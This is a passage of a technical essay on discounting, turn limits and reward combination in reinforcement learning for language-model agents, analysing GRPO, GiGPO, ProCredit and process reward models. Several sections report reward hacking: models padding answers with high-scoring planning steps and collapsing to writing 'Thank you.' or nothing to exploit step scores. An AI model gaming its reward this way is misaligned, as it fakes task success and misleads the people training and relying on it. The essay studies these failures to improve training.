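In his test, the agent's preferences shift over the first ten steps towards taking a break every ten steps. With η = 1, it plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.2 under its first-step preferences. With η = 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then takes the regular breaks. This satisfies its later preferences and lowers the value under its first-step preferences by only 3%, to 3.105. With η = 0, it plays for the first five steps and the value falls to 2.635.

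### Must a group use the same weights every day?

Economists had reached similar results for groups of people. *The aggregation of preferences* (Zuber, 2011) considers social preferences that respect unanimous agreement. Such preferences can be time consistent and independent of history only if individual utilities are additive and the social welfare function is a linear combination of them. They can be stationary only if everyone also has the same constant discount rate.

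Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, study groups that share a single stream of consumption. In their example, Constantine has a discount factor of 0.5 and Patience one of 0.8, and the household maximises the sum of their utilities. It prefers 10 today to 15 tomorrow, because the total utilities are 20 and 15 · (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5. If both options are delayed by a day, it prefers the 15, by 13.35 to 13. In the published version (2015), Jackson and Yariv conclude that if members' time preferences differ, every Pareto efficient, non-dictatorial way of combining their utilities is time-inconsistent.

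Millner and Heal object that this conclusion uses "time-inconsistent" too broadly. The household makes both comparisons today, so it has not changed its mind. Like the committee in the first section, it will reverse its plan only if it gives both members equal weight again tomorrow. If it uses weights of 0.5 and 0.8 instead, it still prefers the 15 when the day comes. The definition that Jackson and Yariv use combines stationarity with time invariance, which is more than dynamic consistency requires.

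The same distinction affects how to read their experiment, in which people chose payment streams for others with different discount factors. Three quarters of these planners showed a bias towards the present, and fewer than 2% were time consistent. If the experiment tested consistency by checking whether a choice stayed the same when both payments moved later, we can't infer from these figures how many planners would have overturned their own plans.

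We cannot tell from the members' own choices whether a group ought to use the same weights every day. Each member discounts at a constant rate and so satisfies both time invariance and dynamic consistency, but the group can have only one of them. Millner and Heal give a natural interpretation of the changing weights, in which welfare at any date means utility over a whole lifetime, including the part already lived, discounted to the first date. Constant weights on the members' lifetime welfare then produce exactly the same choices as changing weights on their future welfare. Because nobody can alter the past, choices about the future cannot determine which description is right.

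Millner and Heal think time invariance is often a poor requirement for a fixed group, but a more plausible description of decisions that pass from one generation to the next. This seems right, because a couple who agreed on a savings plan have a reason to honour it, while people born later did not agree to it. Pitis's worry about the first step controlling the later ones is therefore strongest when the later steps belong to other people.

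### Does a large enough state make the axioms empty?

Adding a clock or a set of weights to the state makes a preference that changes over time look stationary. This suggests an objection to the whole approach, which is that stationarity seems to rule out nothing if a modeler may add anything about the past to the state.

In a task with finitely many steps, any score for finished histories gives a Bellman equation if the state is the whole history so far. The score could be, for example, 1 if the total reward is a prime number and 0 otherwise. A finished history is worth its score, and an unfinished one is worth the expected value of the next history under the best action. No history occurs at two different dates, so any condition that compares the same state at two dates holds trivially. This is the ordinary situation for a language model, whose state is the prompt and all the text so far.

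But even including the complete history in the state cannot make every objective recursive. In the CVaR example, the agent should toss again after tails if heads would have paid 10, but take the sure 4 if heads would have paid only 2. The history after tails doesn't include what heads would have paid. The target b solves the problem only because the agent calculates it in advance from all the branches. Dynamic consistency and independence therefore still rule out CVaR, however much history the state contains.

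Once a state is chosen, whether the axioms hold is also a substantive question. For example, if two histories leave a cleaning robot with the same battery charge but different best behaviour, its state must include more than battery charge. Pitis's impossibility theorem is substantive for the same reason, because it holds the state fixed and shows that something must be added. Haskell's merging test can be used to determine how much. A preference that ignores the past needs no memory, the agent that dislikes falling back needs one yes-or-no fact, and an arbitrary score may need a separate state for every history. A modeler can always restore stationarity by enlarging the state, but the preference determines how large the state must be.

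Over 100 steps with rewards of 0 or 1, a running total takes at most 101 values, while there are about 10³⁰ possible reward histories. A running total is harder to track when rewards can take any value. In *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control with Static Risk Measures* (2026), each step costs between 0 and 1, so the total after t steps can be any number from 0 to t. Rounding each cost to the nearest 0.01 leaves 10,001 possible totals after 100 steps, but can put the total off by as much as 0.5.

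A larger state doesn't always require more data. If the rule for updating the memory is known and the memory doesn't affect the environment, one observed move from s to s′ with reward r shows what would have happened from every running total. An agent that learns a model of its environment can reuse the observation for all of them, so the larger state mostly adds computation. Ordinary Q-learning updates only the value estimate for the total the agent had, so the agent may need to visit the other totals separately.

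Enlarging the state requires the most data when nobody knows how the past matters and the agent has to learn this from people's judgments. If every history is its own state, the agent can't use a judgment about one history to learn about any other. To learn from a limited number of judgments, it has to assume that some histories are equivalent before it has the evidence to test this.

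## Discounting and turn limits in training language-model agents

In each turn, a language-model agent writes an action, such as a search query or a command, and reads the environment's response. Most training gives only one reward, at the end of the attempt, so choosing a return means deciding whether a success after 40 turns should count as much as one after 20.

### Several attempts at one task

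*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) sets out the usual arrangement, in which the agent has at most T turns and an automatic check then scores the whole attempt. The common training method GRPO (group relative policy optimization) needs no learned value function. The model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO compares each attempt's score R with the others:

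A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

This number, the advantage A, applies to every token the model wrote during the attempt. Training makes those tokens more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight attempts succeed, A is 1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure.

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProCredit* that this comparison discards a lot of information. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. If some succeed, a failed attempt that completed most of the task gets the same negative advantage as one that completed none of it. Within an attempt, a turn that solved part of the task gets the same credit as a turn that only looked something up.

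### Tokens and turns

An agent that writes 500 tokens in each of 20 turns takes 10,000 actions if each token counts as an action, but only 20 if each turn does. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025), a collection of training environments for such agents, describes a third option, which treats the whole interaction as a single action. Designers usually apply GRPO to tasks with many turns this way. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025) connects turns to tokens by placing each turn's reward on its last token, since the environment responds only to finished commands.

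*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the token-level and turn-level descriptions give the same return when γ = 1, but with discounting they can differ. A factor of 0.95 per turn leaves 36% of the final reward after 20 turns, however long the turns are. A factor of about 0.9999 per token has the same effect if each turn is 500 tokens long, but leaves only 13% if each turn is 1,000 tokens long. So a per-turn factor encourages the agent to make fewer tool calls, and a per-token factor encourages it to write less. In a token-level model, the per-turn factor is a variable discount factor of the kind that Pitis derived, equal to 1 within a turn and 0.95 at its end.

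Ren and colleagues also found some evidence that turns are the natural unit. They trained a critic to predict the final reward at every token of a search agent's attempts. Differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variation in the critic's predictions within an attempt. The figure comes from a single training run.

### Discounting a single final reward

Nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ = 1, according to the survey by Yang and colleagues. This is safe because every attempt ends. Designers who want shorter outputs usually change the reward, for instance by penalising responses over a set length. The survey describes a γ below 1 as a simple alternative that researchers have hardly explored.

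To see what it would do, compare two plans for a task that pays 1 on success.

| Rule | 20 turns, succeeds 40% of the time | 40 turns, always succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| γ = 0.99 per turn | 0.327 | 0.669 |
| γ = 0.95 per turn | 0.143 | 0.129 |
| γ = 1, cost of 0.01 per turn | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| γ = 1, limit of 30 turns | 0.40 | 0 |

At γ = 0.95, the agent prefers the plan that fails more than half the time. This preference is coherent, since a fixed γ satisfies stationarity and dynamic consistency. An undiscounted agent would make the same choice if each turn carried a 5% risk of being cut off with no reward. But a designer whose users are happy to wait 40 turns doesn't face that risk, so the choice is a mistake for that designer. The choice is also sensitive to γ, since the two plans tie at about γ = 0.955.

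A penalty per turn is often closer than discounting to what a designer wants. Under discounting, a failure is worth 0 whether it comes after one turn or 50, so the agent has no incentive to abandon a hopeless task, whereas a penalty per turn gives it one. Discounting also favors an uncertain finishing time over a certain one with the same mean. At γ = 0.95, an even chance of succeeding after 10 or 30 turns is worth 0.407, while a sure success after 20 is worth 0.358. Under a fixed penalty per turn, the two are equally good.

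### The case for discounting

Liu and colleagues object to γ = 1 because it removes the incentive to solve problems quickly. They trained a small model to find a hidden number between 1 and 50, with the environment reporting after each guess whether the number was larger or smaller. Lower discount factors led to fewer turns and pushed the agent towards binary search. (They give the optimum as log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 turns. Binary search in fact needs 4.86 guesses on average and never more than 6, because a guess can hit the number early.)

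In this number-guessing game, a quick solution is also a reliable one, so the agent never has to trade success for speed. The result shows that discounting shortens attempts, which the designer of such an agent wants, but it doesn't show what happens when good work takes time.

Liu and colleagues also hold that GRPO cannot discount, because it treats the whole interaction as one action. According to Ma and colleagues, Wang and Ammanabrolu similarly view a γ below 1 as incompatible with group-based training over many turns. This view seems too strong, because a designer could score each attempt by γ^T·R, where T is its number of turns, and have GRPO compare the scores. All turns would still receive the same credit, and GRPO's normalisation could magnify small differences in length, but training would favour attempts that finish sooner.

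### Discounting as a way to assign credit

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduced GiGPO, a method that discounts for a different purpose. GiGPO keeps GRPO's comparison of whole attempts and adds a comparison of single turns. When the same environment state recurs, within one attempt or across several, GiGPO groups the actions the agent took there and compares the discounted rewards that followed each action, with γ = 0.95. It adds the results of the two comparisons to get the credit for each turn.

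Suppose an agent in an online shop clicks the wrong item on turn 2, goes back to the results on turn 3, clicks the right item on turn 4 and buys it on turn 5, earning a reward of 10. In another attempt, the agent goes from the same list to the next page of results and fails.

| Action from the list | Discounted reward | Relative to the group's mean |
|---|---|---|
| Right item | 9.50 | +3.48 |
| Wrong item | 8.57 | +2.55 |
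| Next page | 0 | −6.02 |

At γ = 1, the clicks on the right and wrong items would receive equal credit, since both preceded the same purchase. Discounting gives the wrong click slightly less credit because it came earlier, but that credit is still positive.

Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO on ALFWorld, which consists of text-based household tasks, and on WebShop, a simulated shop. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the success rate rose from 72.8% under GRPO to 86.1% under GiGPO on ALFWorld, and from 56.8% to 67.4% on WebShop. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were 12.6 and 9.1 percentage points, respectively. The researchers checked that both comparisons contribute to the gain but did not vary γ, so the gain may come from the grouping alone. *State2State* (2026) uses GiGPO as an alternative to GRPO when testing a new form of preparatory training.

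### Rewards for verified progress

Ma and colleagues varied the discount factor γ in AppWorld, an environment where tasks involve several simulated applications and success is decided by running a list of checks on the final state. During training, ProCredit runs those checks after every turn. The reward for a turn is half the change in the fraction of checks passed, and completing the task earns a further 1.

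A request to move one alarm and switch off two others has three checks. An agent that moves the alarm and switches off only one of the others earns 0.33, while an agent that only reads the list earns nothing. GRPO would treat these two failures alike. ProCredit compares the attempts by their total scores, then adds a credit for each turn. This credit is the reward from that turn onward minus the average over all turns in the group.

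The progress rewards don't change which policies are best if some policy can complete the task with certainty. Otherwise they can, because a policy that succeeds less often may score higher. For example, a policy that succeeds half the time and makes no progress when it fails scores 0.75, while one that succeeds 40% of the time and passes 90% of the checks when it fails scores 0.87.

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes on 90 tasks, with three runs per setting. The table shows the percentage of 168 test tasks that the models completed.

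| Parameters | GRPO | ProCredit, γ = 0.95 | ProCredit, γ = 1 | GiGPO, γ = 0.95 | GiGPO, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 66.3 | 68.5 | 71.5 | 64.5 | 64.7 |
| 9 billion | 72.8 | 68.2 | 78.2 | 69.8 | 75.3 |
| 35 billion | 75.0 | 65.1 | 78.7 | 57.0 | 74.4 |

Removing the discount improved ProCredit by 3, 10 and 13.5 points. The discounted runs varied a lot, with standard deviations of up to 7.4 points, and none of the three gains is significant by itself at the 5% level under Welch's test, which allows for unequal variances. The gains are more convincing together, particularly since GiGPO also improved at the two larger sizes.

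Progress rewards alone did not account for ProCredit's lead over GRPO. When Ma and colleagues added final progress to each attempt's score but gave every turn the same credit, completion rates were 65.4%, 74.8% and 76.4%. So turn-by-turn credit seems to matter, although its advantage is smaller for larger models.

### How discounting shortened the attempts

Under discounting, adding a turn that changes nothing lowers the credit of every earlier turn by 5% of the discounted value of the rewards still to come. Ma and colleagues call this a length tax. It matters most when all attempts at a task succeed, because their total scores are then equal and only the turn-level credit distinguishes them. In more than nine out of ten groups of all-successful attempts, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit. When Ma and colleagues recalculated the credit for the same attempts with γ = 1, this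 was true of only 5% to 16% of the groups.

As one would expect, attempts with γ = 0.95 were shorter than with GRPO, by 9% for the smallest model and 20% for the middle one. For the middle model, lowering γ from 1 to 0.95 cut the average attempt on hard tasks from 31 turns to 24. Its success rate fell from 19.4% to 9.8% on hard tasks and from 78.7% to 64.8% on medium tasks. It also fell from 95.2% to 88.6% on easy tasks, although Ma and colleagues report almost no change on those, which is true of the smallest model.

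When discounting was applied only if every attempt at a task succeeded, the two larger models' completion rates were still about 4.5 percentage points lower than with no discounting, even though speed served only to break ties between successful attempts. The smallest model's completion rate did not fall. A likely reason for the drop is that the same network handles every task, so a tendency toward brevity learned on tasks it has mastered carries over to harder ones.

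The discounted versions of ProCredit and GiGPO also combine two objectives, because they discount the credit for turns but not the comparison of whole attempts. Ignoring normalisation, GiGPO scores an action by the expected value of R + 0.95ⁿR, where R is the reward (1 for success) and n is the number of turns remaining. This is the committee from the opening section, with one member using γ = 1 and the other γ = 0.95.

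When training adds together values computed with different discount factors, the preferred plan can change partway through a task. Suppose the factors are γ = 1 and γ = 0.95, and success earns a reward of 1. A quick finish takes 10 turns and succeeds 85% of the time, while a careful one takes 30 turns and always succeeds. At the moment of choice, the quick finish is worth 1.36 and the careful one 1.21. Judged from 20 turns earlier, they are worth 1.03 and 1.08. The credit for early turns therefore favours the careful plan, but the credit at the moment of choice favours the quick one. Ma and colleagues note that the two parts of their own method share an objective only at γ = 1.

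Training can also discourage padding without discounting. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains search agents with credit for each tool call, based on the probability that a frozen copy of the original model assigns to the correct answer, given the text so far. If d measures how far the copy is from predicting the answer, a call that changes d to d′ earns log(d/d′), so halving the distance earns log 2 ≈ 0.69. These credits add up to the logarithm of the first distance divided by the last. A useless search therefore adds nothing to the total and doesn't reduce the credit for earlier turns.

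The full method lacks this property. It spreads credit over several turns with discounted weights, because a search may only be useful if the agent later opens one of the results. On a benchmark of difficult search questions, the method raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 7.2 to 35.6.

### Turn limits

Even at γ = 1, training gives agents a reason to hurry, because every attempt has a turn limit. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the limit on AppWorld was 50 turns. Unlike a discount, a turn limit does not change the value of plans that fit within it, as the last row of the table of plans shows.

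With a limit, the value of a state depends on the number of turns left, k:

V(s, k) = max over a of E[r + V(s′, k − 1)]

Suppose an agent has a draft answer that is right 60% of the time, and that checking and correcting it takes three turns before a final turn to submit. With four or more turns left, the agent should check, and with fewer it should submit at once. If the state contains only the draft, the best action in that state changes over time, so stationarity fails. Adding the number of turns left to the state restores stationarity. The agent also remains dynamically consistent, because a turn limit fixed at the start is one of Lattimore and Hutter's consistent weightings.

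*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) says that researchers in the field long overlooked this dependence. It recommends that the agent observe the time remaining if the limit is part of the task. If the limit exists only to make training convenient, the learning algorithm should add the estimated value of the last state to the rewards received, as though the episode continued. With this correction, a simulated one-legged robot trained in episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

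GRPO has no value estimate to add at the cut-off, so an attempt that runs out of turns gets the score of the state it reached, usually zero. This makes the turn limit part of the task, whether or not the designer meant it to be, and an agent trained with 50 turns may hurry unnecessarily when a user allows 200.

Papers differ in whether the agent can see the turn limit. Ren and colleagues define the state as a history that includes the step number and any remaining budget. The prompts that Feng and colleagues use give the number of steps taken but not the maximum, which is 50 on ALFWorld and 15 on WebShop. If the maximum is fixed, a model can learn how many steps remain at each step number, but if it changes, the same prompt describes situations with different best actions.

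GiGPO has a related weakness when it compares single turns. It groups visits to the same environment state regardless of turn, so an action on turn 5 may look better than the same action on turn 48 only because the agent still had time to finish.

Wang and Ammanabrolu trained a small model on a text adventure that takes at least 4 steps to solve. With limits of 6, 8, 12 and 16 steps, its success rates were 55%, 73%, 80% and 88%. The 15-point gain from raising the limit from 8 to 16 steps seems substantial, although they conclude that limits beyond 8 steps bring negligible benefits. Part of the increase comes from having more time, since the untrained model also improved, from 5% to 17%.

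Raising the limit from 10 tool calls to 40 increased a trained model's success rate on software repairs from 3% to 22%, though the amount of text allowed also doubled. A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the turn limit, so *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* evaluates agents by both the number of attempts and the number of turns allowed.

### Does the discounted update have an objective?

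As the opening section explained, a discounted update that leaves out the factor γ^t need not be the gradient of any function. Liu and colleagues leave it out when they discount, so the update for turn 40 has the same weight as the update for turn 1. The proof by Nota and Thomas also identifies what goes wrong. The update equals

Σ d(s) × (gradient of the discounted value of s)

where the sum runs over states and d(s) is the probability of starting in s plus (1 − γ) times the expected number of later visits to s. The agent's policy affects how often it visits each state, but the update treats d(s) as fixed. It therefore improves the agent's behaviour in the states it happens to visit and ignores part of the effect of being led there. *Classical Policy Gradient* (2019) gives the same diagnosis.

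At γ = 1, the later visits drop out of d(s) and only the starting states remain. The policy cannot affect those, so the update is the true gradient of the undiscounted return. The problem therefore doesn't apply to GRPO or the undiscounted version of ProCredit, although GRPO's normalisation separately alters the objective. It does apply to Liu and colleagues' method when γ is below 1, and to the turn-level credit in GiGPO and in the discounted version of ProCredit.

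In October 2026, Nota and Thomas revised their paper and narrowed some of its claims. The theorem covers the exact average update under the current policy. It does not cover algorithms such as PPO and GiGPO, which collect a batch of attempts and then improve a function defined by that batch. But GiGPO's function changes with each batch, and the first step on every batch follows the same kind of update as before, so there may still be no single objective for the whole of training.

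If the missing factor were restored, the agent would learn very little about how to finish a task, because at γ = 0.95 the update for turn 50 would have 8% of the weight of the update for turn 1. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) interprets the usual update more favorably, as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return. Practitioners accept the bias because rewards far in the future make the estimates noisy. Nota and Thomas agree that methods without the factor work well in practice and regard the reason as an open question.

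If the discount serves only to reduce noise, ProCredit's results suggest that 0.95 is too low for tasks of 20 or 30 turns, since the bias evidently outweighed the benefit of lower noise. The results are weaker evidence about agents that actually maximise a discounted return, because Ma and colleagues did not discount the comparison of whole attempts and omitted the factor γ^t. A designer who wants faster agents can instead keep γ = 1 and subtract a small penalty from the reward for each turn. That objective has a true gradient, and designers can set the penalty by deciding how much success they would give up to save one turn.

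## Combining step scores and group comparisons in language-model training

Keeping γ = 1 and subtracting a small penalty for each turn gives an agent a clear objective, but other parts of the training algorithm often change that objective. Designers also score single steps, divide by the length of an answer or by the spread of scores in a group, or count only the best of several attempts. Each of these operations can change what training maximises, although papers rarely describe them as ways of combining rewards.

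### Process reward models

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of an answer, such as each line of a calculation. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check of the final answer. PRMs usually learn from steps that people have marked as correct or incorrect, as in the dataset PRM800K. Another method estimates a step's value by completing the answer from that step many times.

PRMs are useful for choosing among finished answers. A language model writes many answers to one question, the PRM scores their steps, and a rule turns each answer's scores into one number. Many researchers take the lowest score, since one wrong step can make a whole calculation wrong. Others use the product or the last score, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that the last score works slightly better than the product.

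Training on such scores has been harder, and the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 listed PRMs among their unsuccessful attempts. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, attribute the difficulty to researchers selecting answers by the minimum score but training on the sum. Their method, PURE, trains on the minimum.

### Why a sum rewards extra steps

The table shows a wrong answer from their training runs. Its first three steps only describe a plan, and the other six are an attempt to carry it out. The last two columns are explained below.

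| Step | Score | Sum from this step on | PURE's return | Softmax version, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 | −0.58 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 | −0.58 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 | −0.01 |

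The scores add up to 2.54 even though the answer is wrong, because the planning steps contribute 2.71. Training on the sum makes planning more likely and calculating less likely, so the model learns to plan without solving anything. The minimum also stays within the range of a single score, whereas a sum can grow with every added step.

This problem depends on where zero falls on the scoring scale. If we subtract 1 from every score, no step scores above 0, so padding can no longer raise the sum, but long correct answers now do worse than short ones. The shift does not change how the minimum ranks answers. Cheng and colleagues compare the minimum only with the unshifted sum.

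### The minimum-based return

Let w be the step with the lowest score in an answer of n steps. PURE gives step t the return

G = min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and G = 0 if t > w.

Steps up to the worst one share the blame for it, and later steps get 0 because they no longer affect the minimum. To implement this, PURE replaces each score by

r*_i = r_i · exp(−r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/T)

and adds up the new scores as usual, with γ = 1. The fraction is a softmax weight that favours low scores. As T approaches 0, the worst step keeps its score, all other scores vanish, and the sum from step t onward becomes G. Existing training code therefore needs only one change, but it has to wait for the whole answer, since each weight depends on later scores too.

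Giving a return of 0 to steps after the worst one can make training favour a poor step over a good one, a problem that Cheng and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose the first step scores 0.3 and the model can finish with a step that scores 0.9 or 0.2. The 0.9 step gets a return of 0 because the first step is still the worst. The 0.2 step becomes the worst and gets a return of 0.2, so training favours it even though it lowers the minimum from 0.3 to 0.2. The softmax version has the same problem, with returns of about 0.002 for the 0.9 step and 0.15 for the 0.2 step.

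A correct version would give each step the final minimum minus the lowest score before that step. The two finishes would then get 0 and −0.1. This fault matters only when the scores are positive, so it mostly affects answers that the PRM rates as sound.

### Whether the state contains the worst score

PURE's return for a step depends on the steps before it. In the table, the last step scores −0.32 but gets a return of 0 because an earlier step scored −0.70. After eight good steps, its return would have been −0.32. Taking the minimum therefore violates Koopmans' separability, and when outcomes are random, the best next step can depend on the worst score so far.

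This causes no difficulty in principle for a model that writes a single answer. The PRM computes its scores from text that is already part of the state, so the state determines the worst score, and the network only has to learn to infer it.

An agent that shortens its own history can lose track of its worst score so far. In *Self-Credit*, Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) train search agents that replace their history with a summary whenever it grows too long. Two histories with different worst scores could then lead to the same summary. To use the minimum with such an agent, a designer would have to add the worst score to the summary.

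### How well PURE works

Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 competition problems. They compared verifiable rewards, PRM scores alone, and a mixture in which a tenth of the problems also had a verifiable reward. The table gives the average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Verifiable rewards | PRM scores | PRM scores and 10% verifiable |
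|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Training with the sum instead of the minimum collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy had fallen to about 30%, well below the untrained model's. PRM-based training with the minimum matched the accuracy of training with verifiable rewards in about 30% of the steps on one benchmark, MATH-500.

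The best result, 53.3%, depends heavily on one small benchmark, AMC23, where the mixture scored 82.5% and the other two methods each scored 60%. The gap is nine problems if the benchmark has 40. On the other four benchmarks, the mixture averaged 46.0%, and the other methods averaged 45.4% and 45.3%. The mixture's advantage is broader for the other two models, where it still leads verifiable rewards by about 3.5 points when AMC23 is excluded. The figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't show any later collapse.

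Such collapses did happen when models were trained with PRM scores alone. The model eventually learned to write "Thank you." or nothing at all, in one run at training step 270. Cheng and colleagues explain that the PRM's score for a step doesn't depend on whether anything follows it. Using the minimum step score makes the problem worse, because a single polite phrase that scores 0.9 gets a higher reward than a full solution whose weakest step scores 0.8.

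*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reran PURE's code on the same three models with several random seeds. It compared a PRM trained on human labels with one that used another language model's probabilities to learn to locate errors. With the first PRM, training collapsed within 50 steps on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and after several hundred on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, even though both runs used the minimum. With the second, neither of these models showed any sign of exploiting the scores, but Qwen2.5-7B exploited both PRMs. So the choice of PRM can matter more than the use of the minimum. The reruns show that PURE doesn't make a PRM safe to train on, even if it solves the problem of good steps compensating for wrong ones, as the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) says.

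### Adding logarithms, or not adding at all

A sum can also penalise a single bad step severely. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), a model estimates h_t, the probability that step t contains the first error, given that all earlier steps were right. The reward for the step is log(1 − h_t), and the rewards add up to the logarithm of the probability that the whole answer is correct. No reward is above 0, so adding steps never raises the total, and no number of good steps can offset one that is almost certainly wrong. This rule is an ordinary undiscounted sum and, unlike the minimum, satisfies separability.

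Without verifiable rewards, the method averaged 48.5% on six benchmarks, compared with 42.2% for PURE. The largest gap, on the AIME 2024 competition, was five problems out of 30, and the two methods used different reward models as well as different rules. The logarithm can also lead the rule to rank an approach higher even though it succeeds less often. An approach with a fixed 40% chance of being correct scores −0.92, while one that leads with equal probability to a 90% or a 10% chance scores −1.20, even though it succeeds half the time.

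In *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) train agents using a ready-made model to score whether each step made progress. They add the standardised score to the credit for that step only, which amounts to a discount factor of 0 for step scores. On ALFWorld, this raised the success rate of GRPO from 66.3% to 90.0%.

They acknowledge that the extra term can change which policy training settles on. In WebShop, an untrained agent buys the wrong products, so buying scores low and searching scores high, and the credit would teach the agent to keep searching. Comparing each step only with others of its kind, such as purchases with purchases, removes this incentive.

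### Baselines

GRPO compares each answer with the average of its group. Subtracting an average does not change the objective, because the probabilities π(a) of all possible actions always add up to 1. If b does not depend on the action, its expected contribution to the update is

E[b ∇log π(a)] = b Σ ∇π(a) = b ∇1 = 0

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The group average includes the answer's own score, but in a group of M answers this only multiplies the expected update by (M − 1)/M. A baseline therefore affects how noisy the updates are without changing the objective they optimize.

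Group comparison also gives some credit to individual steps. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) points out that when several answers begin with the same text, their combined update in effect scores that text by their average result. If three of four answers with the same opening are correct, the opening's effective score is 0.75.

A small change to a baseline can alter what training rewards. Cheng and colleagues subtracted an average step score once for every step, which penalised answers with more steps, and the model learned to write everything as one very long step.

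Multiplying the credit also distorts the objective. Yin and colleagues ask the agent to cite the turns that mattered and increase the credit of cited turns in successful attempts. If an agent cites a useless search only when it succeeds, that search gains more credit from successes than it loses from failures. They limit this by comparing citations across the group and removing the increase when failed attempts cite a similar turn. A distorted objective can still be useful, since their agents beat the strongest alternative by 8.5 and 5.6 points on a search benchmark.

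### Dividing by answer length

The original form of GRPO averages the update over the tokens of each answer before averaging over answers. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that this biases training towards shorter answers among correct ones and longer answers among wrong ones. A token in a correct answer of 100 tokens gets ten times the credit of a token in a correct answer of 1,000, while each token in a wrong answer is penalised less when the answer is longer.

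To see what the update maximises, let R be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, L the answer's length and p the current success rate. Apart from a constant factor, the expected update is the gradient of

E[(R − p)/L]

with p treated as fixed. Without p, this would be the average reward per token. The baseline is no longer neutral, since p/L depends on the answer.

One approach might take 100 tokens and be right 60% of the time, while another takes 1,000 tokens and is always right. If the model answers half its attempts correctly, the short approach is worth (0.6 − 0.5)/100 = 0.001 and the long one 0.5/1,000 = 0.0005, so training favours the less accurate approach. Once the success rate passes about 56%, training favours the long approach instead. Because the success rate p changes during training but the update treats it as fixed, the update is generally not the gradient of any function,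 much like the discounted update that Nota and Thomas analysed.

Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source implementations of PPO that they examined, and suspect that it is a habit from pretraining, where every text block has the same length. Their version of GRPO, called Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead and does not divide by the standard deviation. In their tests, answers stopped getting longer once the reward levelled off, and wrong answers became much shorter. Since they made both changes together, the comparison does not show how much each contributed. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the effect of length as minor in GRPO, where correct and wrong answers roughly balance, and larger in a related method, GSPO.

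### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. For right-or-wrong answers and a large group, this is √(p(1 − p)), so the expected update for a question is

E[(R − p) ∇log π] / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇p / √(p(1 − p))

This is the gradient of a function h(p) whose slope is 1/√(p(1 − p)). To find h, write p = sin²φ. Then dp = 2 sin φ cos φ dφ and √(p(1 − p)) = sin φ cos φ, so dh = 2 dφ and

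h(p) = 2 arcsin √p

Dividing by the variance instead would give the logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

The distortion is weaker in small groups. With eight answers per question, a question with a 1% success rate gets about 1.4 times the weight of one with a 50% rate, rather than five times, according to the formula Davis and Recht derive for finite groups.

For a single question, h ranks policies by their success rate, so independence holds, but it fails across questions. Suppose policy C answers one question correctly half the time and another never, and policy D does the reverse. Both have an average h of 0.79. An agent that tosses a coin before each answer to choose between C and D succeeds on each question 25% of the time. Independence requires this mixture to be exactly as good as C, but its average h is 1.05. The objective also ranks a policy with a 20% success rate on both questions,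 which has an average h of 0.93, above C, even though C's average success rate is 25%.

This helps settle a disagreement about what the division does. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) treats it as a way to adapt the size of each update, while *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) argues that it is part of the objective. For a single question with right-or-wrong answers, the division changes only the size of the update. When many questions share a network, a larger update for one question gives that question more weight in the total, so the objective changes.

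With graded scores, dividing by the standard deviation can reverse preferences even within one question. *GradAlign* (2026) gives a counterexample with groups of two, where the division leaves only the sign of the difference between the scores. Suppose one approach scores 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0, while another always scores 1. The second approach scores higher in 60% of direct comparisons, so training favours it, although its mean score is 1 and the first approach's is 4. The problem disappears in very large groups, because the standard deviation is effectively the same for every answer to the question.

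### Training for the best of k attempts

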